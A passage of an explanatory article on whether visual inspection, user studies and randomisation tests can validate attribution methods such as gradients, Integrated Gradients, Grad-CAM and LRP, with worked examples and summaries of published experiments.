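# Whether visual inspection and perturbation experiments can validate attribution methods

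## What attribution methods compute and what it means to validate one

An attribution method gives each part of a model's input a score for its importance to the model's output. The parts might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the individual values in a row of medical measurements. With images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap (called a "saliency map" in many papers) and lay it over the picture. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation).

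Researchers have long relied mainly on two checks to decide which heatmaps to believe. They look at whether the heatmaps mark sensible things, and they remove the highlighted pixels to see whether the output changes. How much either check can establish depends on what the scores mean, and common methods do not all compute the same quantity.

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. Such a network takes in an image as a list of N numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_N), and returns one score S_c(x) for each class c, such as "dog" or "teapot". *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the attribution task as finding N numbers R₁, …, R_N for a given network, image and target class, where each is the contribution of one input number to the target score. The target is usually the class that the network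 predicted. Heatmaps commonly show positive contributions in red and negative ones, which lower the score, in blue. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, so the user also has to merge three scores into one, and the way they do this changes how the heatmap looks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes two conventions for gradient heatmaps, one that adds the absolute values and one that keeps only the largest.

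### The methods, on a model with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness a and b between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the model's single output is f = 2a + 4b. When a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the output is 4.2. This formula describes the model completely, so the model is a good example for showing what each method returns.

The simplest score is the **gradient**:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

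The gradient measures how fast the class score changes with a tiny change in each pixel. One could estimate it by changing each pixel slightly in turn and rerunning the network, but backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes all N values in one forward and one backward pass. For the two-pixel model, the gradient is (2, 4) regardless of the pixels' brightness.

Gradient heatmaps of real networks tend to look like speckle. **SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over n copies of the image, each with random noise ε added, so that the speckle partly cancels:

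$$R_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}$$

The two-pixel model has the same gradient everywhere, so the average is again (2, 4). Some versions average absolute values instead. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

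**Guided Backpropagation** alters the backward pass itself. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input z when it is positive and zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation lets a gradient g through such a unit whenever z is positive. In the definition that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) give in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the guided version also sets negative gradients to zero at each unit:

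$$g \;\rightarrow\; g \cdot \mathbf{1}[z>0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[g>0]$$

The idea is to keep only the signals that increase the score. The two-pixel model has no ReLU units, so the result is the plain gradient.

**Grad-CAM** works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose output is a stack of coarse grids Aᵏ, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid's Z cells, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part:

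$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heatmap thus shows where the patterns that favour the class occur. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the grids measure 7 by 7, so the map begins as 49 cells that software stretches to the size of the photograph. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that each cell depends on a much larger area of the image than the patch it covers after stretching, and that the stretching has no theoretical justification. Grad-CAM does not apply to the two-pixel model because that model has no convolutional layer.

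The remaining methods aim at something other than a rate of change. **Gradient times input** multiplies the slope by the amount of the pixel that is present:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the two-pixel model, gradient times input gives (1.8, 2.4), which adds up to the output, 4.2. On a nonlinear network, it can fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both assign zero to the only input.

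**Integrated Gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids the flat spot by averaging the slope along a straight line. The line starts at a reference input x′, which stands for "nothing present", and ends at the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the flat example, with 0 as the reference input, the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the reference, which is one of several axioms from which the method derives. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough to approximate the integral within 5 per cent. On a linear model, the slope is the same at every step, so the formula reduces to weight times (input minus reference input). The two pixels receive 1.8 and 2.4 when the reference is black,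 and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 when it is mid-grey (0.5).

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it supplied. A common rule gives unit i the following share of the scores R_j that the units j in the next layer hold:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{h_i\,w_{ij}}{q_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(q_j)}\,R_j, \qquad q_j = b_j + \sum_k h_k\,w_{kj}$$

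Here h_i is the activity of unit i, w_ij is the weight from unit i to unit j, and q_j is the total input to unit j, including its bias b_j. The small number ε keeps the denominator away from zero. The rule divides the two-pixel model's 4.2 into 1.8 and 2.4. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, although the two formulas look very different.

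**Occlusion** dispenses with gradients. It replaces one pixel or patch with a fixed value v and records how far the class score falls:

$$R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = v]})$$

Its results depend on the size of the patch as well as on v. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the scores concentrate on the photograph's main subject only when the grey patches are large.

**Shapley-value methods** borrow from game theory a rule for sharing a joint payoff. They put the pixels into the image one at a time in random order and take the average change in the score when pixel i arrives:

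$$R_i = \sum_{T}\frac{|T|!\,(N-|T|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

T runs over all sets of the other pixels, and v(T) is the class score when only the pixels in T keep their values. An exact calculation needs 2ᴺ such scores, and Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Software therefore samples the orders at random, and often treats patches of an image as single features.

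| Method | Scores for (a, b), measured from black | Scores for (a, b), measured from mid-grey |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, signed SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation | (2, 4); no reference needed | (2, 4); no reference needed |
| Gradient times input, LRP | (1.8, 2.4) | no such option in the formulas above |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion, Shapley values | (1.8, 2.4) | (0.8, 0.4) |

The methods in each row agree because the model is linear. Deep networks are not linear, so methods in the same row can disagree. Take the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), measured from (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line between the two points. Shapley values give ½ to each input, because whichever is added second raises the output from 0 to 1. Occlusion gives 1 to each, because removing either brings the output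 to 0, so the attributions sum to twice the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, compare the first two results and call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

### "Importance" needs a question

Which of the two pixels mattered more depends on how we define "mattered". Per unit of brightness, b has twice the effect of a. Compared with a black image, b also adds more, 2.4 against 1.8. Compared with a mid-grey image, however, a adds twice as much as b. These answers differ even though the model is known completely and the calculations involve no approximation or noise.

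A rate of change and a contribution can also rank the inputs in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient favours the second investment by almost ten to one, which is what matters to someone with new money to invest. But if an investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. Yeh and colleagues (2019) conclude in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* that attributions of the two types should be compared separately. Anyone who ranks gradient maps against Integrated Gradients maps on one scale has chosen one of these two questions over the other, usually without saying so.

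The reference input needs the same scrutiny. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, because input minus reference is zero. Mucsányi and colleagues use the example of a black camera, whose pixels very probably help the network to output "camera" but are left blank in the heatmap. The zero is correct if the question is what the image added to a black one. But most people who look at a heatmap want to know which part of the picture led to the label, and the zero is misleading about that.

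An attribution method defines the quantity it computes, so its scores are always correct for that quantity. For example, the gradient correctly measures how the model's output responds to a tiny change in one pixel, but Mucsányi and colleagues warn against confusing this with identifying the causes of a prediction. Validating an attribution method means showing that people can use its scores to answer a stated question about the model that they have a reason to ask.

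Those reasons vary. Adebayo and colleagues list regulatory requirements, debugging and the search for bias, and Sundararajan and colleagues describe several uses of their own. They computed heatmaps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, so that specialists could judge how far to trust a grade and decide borderline cases. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, they found that the word "charles" acted as a trigger for "yes/no" because it happened to go with that label in the training data. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which the team traced to a flaw in the network's architecture. A wrong heatmap would have had different consequences in each case. The team could confirm the chemistry finding by inspecting the architecture, but a doctor with a patient waiting has nothing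 comparable to check the heatmap against.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. An explanation can have either without the other. In one of their examples, a separate component trained on explanations that people wrote produces a text to accompany each decision. The texts will sound right, but nothing ties them to the process that produced the decision. Conversely, if a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap would mark the water, and many viewers would think the method had failed.

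Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, the worst case may be one that is plausible but unfaithful. People may re-examine a heatmap that looks wrong, but they tend to stop checking once it looks right.

Even specialists easily fall into this confusion. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a translation system and reported that the results made intuitive sense because the German "und" received its score mostly from "and", and "morgen" mostly from "morning". Mucsányi and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The heatmap may well be faithful, since it would be surprising if the system had ignored "morning" altogether. But a procedure that looked the words up in a dictionary, without using the network, would have produced much the same heatmap, so the match does little to validate the method.

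### The missing answer key

A classifier can be graded by comparing its predictions with human-supplied labels, but nobody can supply such labels for an attribution. A person can draw a box around the dog in a photograph, but that box depends only on the image and its label, so it would be the same for two networks that rely on different pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also marked pixels on the leaf. Those pixels would count as errors when scored against a box around the butterfly, even if the network used the leaf as a clue and the method was right to mark them.

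A network's developers can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, but they have no agreed way to translate that arithmetic into one number per pixel. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that this makes validation circular, because a true explanation to test against would itself be the explanation researchers were looking for. They add that any explanation much simpler than the network must leave something out, so validation cannot require a perfect match. Researchers can avoid the problem by building models or data whose workings they know in advance, but the models people want to explain are not normally built this way. The position is similar for language models in late 2026. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can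 vary between tasks and models.

Without a known correct attribution to compare against, a bad test result can have more than one cause. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method. Suppose the boat classifier's heatmap marks the water. The network may rely on water, in which case the heatmap is faithful and the fault lies with the network. Or the network may rely on the hull, and the attribution method has put the scores in the wrong place. To decide, a researcher runs a simple removal test, painting the water grey and running the network again, and the score for "boat" drops. A drop is expected if the network relies on water. It is also expected if the network relies on the hull but gives poor results on any photograph with a large grey area, because its training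 set contained none. The test leaves both explanations open and adds the altered image as a third possible source of error.

Sundararajan and colleagues responded by using axioms instead of such tests to choose their method. They argued that this rules out errors of the attribution method. It does not rule out errors from the other two sources, and Mucsányi and colleagues object that different axioms single out a different method.

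## Judging heatmaps by eye: experiments with people and cases from applied work

Researchers who propose an attribution method often support it by printing a few photographs with heatmaps from their own method and from older ones, where the new heatmap covers the pictured object, such as a dog, more neatly. Researchers who work on text make similar comparisons with coloured words. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) reproduces an example from Murdoch and colleagues, who compare how three methods colour the phrase "used to be my favorite" in a Yelp review. Readers know that "used to be" turns the praise into a complaint, so a method whose colours match that reading looks better.

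Researchers have also automated visual inspection. In the pointing game, a program checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Other scores measure how much the highlighted area and the box overlap. *Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for heatmaps, likewise treats agreement with human reasoning as part of a heatmap's quality. These scores are more repeatable than a reader's impression, but they still compare the heatmap with a person's idea of what matters in the picture.

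That comparison can mislead in both directions, as *AttributionLab* (2023) explains. For the boat classifier, there are four possible cases:

| | Heatmap marks the boat | Heatmap marks the water |
|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the boat | Faithful, and the viewer approves | Unfaithful, and the viewer rightly objects |
| Network relies on the water | Unfaithful, but the viewer approves | Faithful, but the viewer objects |

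The viewer can see which column applies but not which row, so approval and objection say little about faithfulness.

### Planted bugs

To measure what people learn from heatmaps, researchers need models with known defects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and checked which ones the heatmaps revealed.

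The heatmaps did best when the network relied on a misleading background. The team pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network correctly classified 97 per cent of test backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned the backgrounds. The team then compared heatmaps from 15 methods with an ideal one that assigns all the importance to the background, using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and random ones close to 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but the other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. Against a more lenient target, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. These higher scores are weaker evidence, because the team built that target partly from each method's own heatmap of the empty background.

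Wrong training labels barely changed the heatmaps. The team flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images, then compared the heatmap for a mislabelled image with the one from a network that had learned the correct label. Similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods, so a developer looking for labelling errors would have noticed little. The third bug was the accidental re-initialisation of a network's weights, which hardly changed the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods.

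The last bug was an input of the wrong kind. The team gave pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothes, to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ordinary photographs. The gradient heatmap from the digit network had a similarity of 0.70 to the heatmap from a network trained on clothes. The rank correlation between their pixel scores was only 0.001, so the heatmaps looked alike even though their rankings of the pixels were almost unrelated. Arithmetic explains part of the resemblance for some methods. Integrated Gradients with a black reference leaves black pixels blank, as with the black camera, so the outline of a shirt on a black background appears whatever the network has learned.

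Adebayo and colleagues then ran an experiment with 54 people recruited through a university mailing list, more than 80 per cent of whom reported some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They looked at photographs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients). They rated whether the model was ready for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") and gave a reason. One of the five models was sound. Of the other four, one had a re-initialised top layer, one was trained on random labels, one was trained on photographs with a fixed background for each breed, and one was tested on breeds absent from its training data.

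Participants firmly rejected the models with random labels, a re-initialised layer or unfamiliar breeds, mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely cited the heatmaps. The model that had learned backgrounds was a better test of the heatmaps because the team showed it dogs on the expected backgrounds, where its predictions showed little sign of the flaw. Its median rating was 2 with gradient or SmoothGrad heatmaps and 3 with Integrated Gradients. Most participants said the heatmap had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, its mean rating was 3.05, slightly above the sound model's 2.81.

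The experiment had no group that worked without heatmaps, so it cannot show how much the heatmaps contributed. Many people are also familiar with dog breeds, and the team notes that participants might behave differently in a field where they cannot judge the predictions themselves. People who need an explanation are usually in that position.

### When nobody knows what to look for

The researchers in the background experiment knew what the heatmap should highlight, but a developer who receives a finished model usually does not. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who is given a model that detects knee arthritis in X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. The tag is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right label in the training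 data but has no real connection to it.

The team trained models to rely on such a cue and asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of them had trained a model before. The team warned one group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw only the model's predictions, and the rest saw one of two other kinds of explanation. One was TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as "tag". The other was a list of the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

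| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Model using the cue, no warning | Model using the cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps lowered the defective model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, and adding a warning did not lower it further. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the model.

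The engineer may also see no sign of the defect in X-rays without the tag. On such images, the heatmaps did not clearly distinguish a model that relied on the tag from one that did not. When the tag was present, the methods tended to highlight it even in models that ignored it. Even researchers who knew about a blurred background found it hard to detect. Real cues can be just as diffuse. The paper cites work by Badgeley and colleagues on a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, and a scanner's influence need not be confined to one patch that a heatmap could mark.

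*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. Both papers compare explanations from models that use a cue with those from models that do not. A measurable difference is encouraging, but the engineer has only one model and can't compare it with a version that doesn't use the cue.

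### Whether heatmaps help people

A heatmap might still be worth having if people make better decisions with it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay users, who decided whether a classifier's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some groups also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the highest class score. Another group saw the three most similar training images with the same label. The study also included a control map from a program that outlines the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier.

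| Users saw, besides label and confidence | Accuracy on everyday categories (ImageNet), % | Accuracy on dog breeds, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Control map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On dog breeds, users shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or the similar images did significantly worse than users shown no explanation.

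These averages come from a difficult mix of photographs, a third of which the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the unaltered ImageNet photographs by how common each kind is in practice, the heatmaps looked more useful, with accuracy of 88.8 per cent with a heatmap against 84.8 per cent with the confidence score alone. But the control map also improved accuracy over the classifier working alone, so a heatmap can help people with this task even if it contains no information about the classifier, perhaps by directing their attention to the object.

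After a pilot, the researchers had dropped the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (a Shapley-value method) because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful, so the results cover only methods that had already passed a visual inspection. In a small follow-up with machine-learning experts, the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68 per cent and the six who used similar images averaged 77 per cent.

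In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested something closer to faithfulness: whether heatmaps teach people to predict what a model will do. They recruited 1,150 people online. Each participant studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. Participants then predicted the model's output on seven new images without heatmaps, and went through this cycle three times. Hiding the heatmaps during the test matters because a heatmap can reveal the answer. One control group studied heatmaps that marked visually striking areas and were unrelated to the model.

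How much the heatmaps helped depended on the task. The first model told huskies from wolves by the background, and half of the examples showed it making mistakes, so knowing about dogs was not enough to predict its outputs. By the last round, participants without heatmaps predicted 63 per cent of the outputs correctly, those with control heatmaps 61 per cent, and those with Grad-CAM 84 per cent. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. This is good evidence that some heatmaps carried information about the model. The second model sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard for a layperson to tell apart. For this model, the plain gradient was among the best methods, though it had been one of the least useful for the husky model, and Grad-CAM's advantage was not significant. The third model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped people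 predict its outputs.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where the important pixels are but not what makes them important. If the heatmap marks the ears of both foxes, a viewer cannot tell whether the model uses their shape, size or colour. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

Both teams also checked whether automatic scores predict how much a heatmap helps users. Nguyen and colleagues compared users' accuracy with the pointing game and two other measures of agreement with a hand-drawn box. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. Colin and colleagues used a removal test and found no positive relationship, and possibly a weak negative one. The removal test may still measure faithfulness well, because faithfulness and usefulness are different properties that need separate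 tests. A heatmap for the fox model could be perfectly faithful and still not help anyone, and the control map in the other study helped without being faithful at all.

### User studies in 2026

Several recent studies ask people for their opinion of a heatmap, which is easier than testing what they learned from it. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw heatmaps from four methods side by side and chose the one that gave the "clearest and most accurate explanation". People can judge clarity by looking, but the only accuracy they can judge that way is how well the heatmap fits the object. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient heatmaps from three differently trained classifiers on whether each explanation was sufficient and whether it made them trust the classification, though more trust is an improvement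 only if the classifier is trustworthy.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used a more demanding design. Its 200 participants looked at photographs of at least two objects, with heatmaps made for a text prompt they could not see, and learned the correct target only after answering. This tests whether the heatmap shows which object the prompt named, but a program that found that object without using the model under study could still do well. *ConEx* (2026) states that its study with 58 participants measures how understandable its explanations are. Participants matched a highlighted part of an image to one of five candidate concepts, and the researchers measured how similarly different people described the same concept.

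*CoAX* (2026) studied how people reason with attribution scores for tabular data, shown as coloured bars. Participants learned to add up or count the bars and predict the label with the larger total. This can work without understanding the model, because the total often reveals the model's output. Colin and colleagues avoided this kind of leak by hiding the heatmaps during the test. Some *CoAX* participants found the scores confusing and went back to reasoning without them.

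### Game-playing agents, X-rays and segmentation

Researchers who interpret heatmaps in their own work face the same difficulties as these participants. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed papers on agents that learn to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. They collected 46 heatmap-based claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers. Forty of the claims were explanations of the behaviour, and only three came with further experiments. Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

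The team then tested three such readings by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known account, agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim at it. Heatmaps seem to support this, because they highlight the tunnel. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight grew weaker in one direction and stronger in the other. In Amidar, a maze game, heatmaps appeared to highlight nearby enemies more than distant ones. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

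The remaining case is the score on the Amidar screen, which was often highlighted as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. All four changes affected how well the agent played, usually because it died earlier, but the highlighting stayed much the same. The heatmap correctly highlighted something that affected the agent's play, but it did not show how the agent used the score or when changing it would do harm. These experiments are evidence against people's interpretations of the heatmaps more than against the attribution methods, since a heatmap can highlight the right pixels and still be misinterpreted.

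Doctors may want a heatmap to show where the disease is, so agreement with human judgement has practical value of its own. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a paper on glaucoma, summarises two chest X-ray studies. Arun and colleagues (2021) applied eight methods to networks for pneumonia and collapsed lungs, and concluded that heatmaps need more scrutiny before use in medical imaging. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with a human benchmark. Grad-CAM did best, but the heatmaps from all seven differed significantly from the benchmark. The mismatch could mean that the methods misrepresent what the networks use, or that the networks use something other than the diseased area. Either is a good reason not to rely on the heatmap to find a lesion, but only the first is a fault in the attribution method.

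*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, another chest X-ray study, tested heatmaps by keeping only the highest-scored parts of an image and recording the classifier's prediction score. Grad-CAM scored 0.594 and a variant called ScoreCAM scored 0.491, both below the 0.683 for a random mask used as a control. The researchers had found the heatmaps from these two methods more focused and easier to explain, and they concluded that the measure should be used with caution. They may be right, since a classifier can behave oddly when most of an image is missing. But the heatmaps' appearance is not evidence against the measure, because a focused heatmap can still be wrong.

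Segmentation models label every pixel of an image instead of the image as a whole. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) write that people still almost always judge attribution maps for these models by how plausible they look. Their benchmark replaces the highest-scored fifth of the pixels inside an object with an average value and measures how far the model's confidence in that object falls. It also measures the effect of high-scored pixels outside the object and tests whether the maps stay stable when the image changes slightly.

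Sakib and colleagues compared attribution methods on three models and two datasets. A method that masks regions of the image did best on the removal test, while a gradient method gave the most stable heatmaps and ran fastest. Visual inspection of a page of examples could not have revealed this trade-off. However, the ranking depends on their choice of test, which favored the masking method because that method computes its scores from the same fall in confidence that the test measures.

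### What inspection is good for

With a gradient method, a developer can produce hundreds of heatmaps in minutes and look through them for anything strange, without training another model or recruiting participants. *AttributionLab* calls human evaluation flawed but still considers it useful for debugging. Atrey and colleagues recommend heatmaps for exploration, as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

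Inspection has a record of success in this role. In the best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, which approximates a model around one input with a simpler model, to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. They had trained it on biased data, so they knew the problem was real. Colin and colleagues later built a similar classifier and confirmed that heatmaps helped people predict its behaviour. In the Amidar example, the researchers had not planted the cue. They were surprised to see the score highlighted, then changed it and found that it affected the agent's play. Sundararajan and colleagues found the flaw in their chemistry network in the same way.

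The follow-up test can be simple when the suspected cue is visible. To check whether their models relied on a hospital tag, Adebayo and colleagues pasted the tag onto X-rays that lacked it and measured how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the tag. They classed a model as relying on the tag if the prediction switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10 per cent. A developer who sees a highlighted tag can run the same test in an afternoon. The highlight alone could be a false alarm, since the same study found that heatmaps also marked the tag in models that ignored it.

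## Randomisation tests: heatmaps that barely change when the model is destroyed

A viewer cannot tell by looking at a heatmap whether the attribution method used what the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, tests this by computing a heatmap, destroying what the network has learned, and computing the heatmap again for the same image. If the two heatmaps match, the method was not using what the network had learned. The test does not require knowing the correct heatmap, because it only checks whether the heatmap changes.

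### The two tests

The main experiment uses Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The researchers first replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers. They recompute the heatmap, randomise the next block down as well, and repeat this until, after 17 stages, no trained weights remain. In a variant, they randomise one layer or block at a time and leave the others as trained, which shows how much the heatmap depends on each part of the network. They also run the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on Fashion-MNIST.

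The team measured similarity in several ways, including SSIM and the rank correlation between pixel scores. They calculated the rank correlation with both signed scores and absolute values, which treat strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it alike. To calibrate the measures, they compared real heatmaps with random noise, and all the measures came out at about zero.

In the other test, the researchers shuffle the training labels and train a new network until it predicts the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. It can do this only by memorising the images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The researchers then compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and a network trained on them produced the same heatmaps as before, those heatmaps could not explain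 how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

| Method | Weights randomised from the top down | Training labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and breaks into scattered patches |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Looks similar, but the signed rank correlation falls to about zero | Signs change, but the outline of the input remains |
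| Guided Backpropagation | Barely changes until the lower layers are random | Changes, but still gives positive scores to most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map pixel by pixel, also failed the weight test. Grad-CAM by itself passed, but less clearly than the gradient. Measured by SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the two guided methods' maps.

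Adebayo and colleagues originally reported that Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps did not change at all, even when every weight was random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) got different heatmaps in *When Explanations Lie* and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical when early layers were randomised. In an erratum, Adebayo and colleagues state that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights of the higher layers, but that randomising the lower layers distorts the map. The map from a completely random network still closely resembles the input image. The correction matters for one of the original paper's most striking examples, in which a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays gave virtually the same heatmap whether its weights were trained or completely random.

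### Integrated Gradients and the signs of the scores

Whether Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test depends on whether one compares its scores or its heatmaps. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by measurement. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the researchers who had proposed Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that this test had discarded the signs of the scores. They printed the sum of the signed scores under each heatmap in a series from a progressively randomised digit network. Integrated Gradients passes the test when the signs are kept.

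*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addressed this objection by reporting results with both signed and absolute values. When the team randomised Inception v3, the signed rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the shape of the bird in the test photograph remained visible after several more blocks were randomised. The researchers concluded that an analyst could mistake a heatmap from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

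Both sides are right, because a program that reads the signed scores can tell the trained network from the random one, while a person looking at a heatmap of absolute values probably cannot. Many published heatmaps use absolute values.

### How the image gets into the heatmap

Multiplication by the input explains the split result. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients (with a black reference) both multiply each pixel's brightness by some form of gradient. In a randomised network, that gradient is close to noise. The table below shows four pixels with two unrelated sets of made-up random gradients.

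| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient A | Score A | Gradient B | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.6 | −0.54 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.56 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

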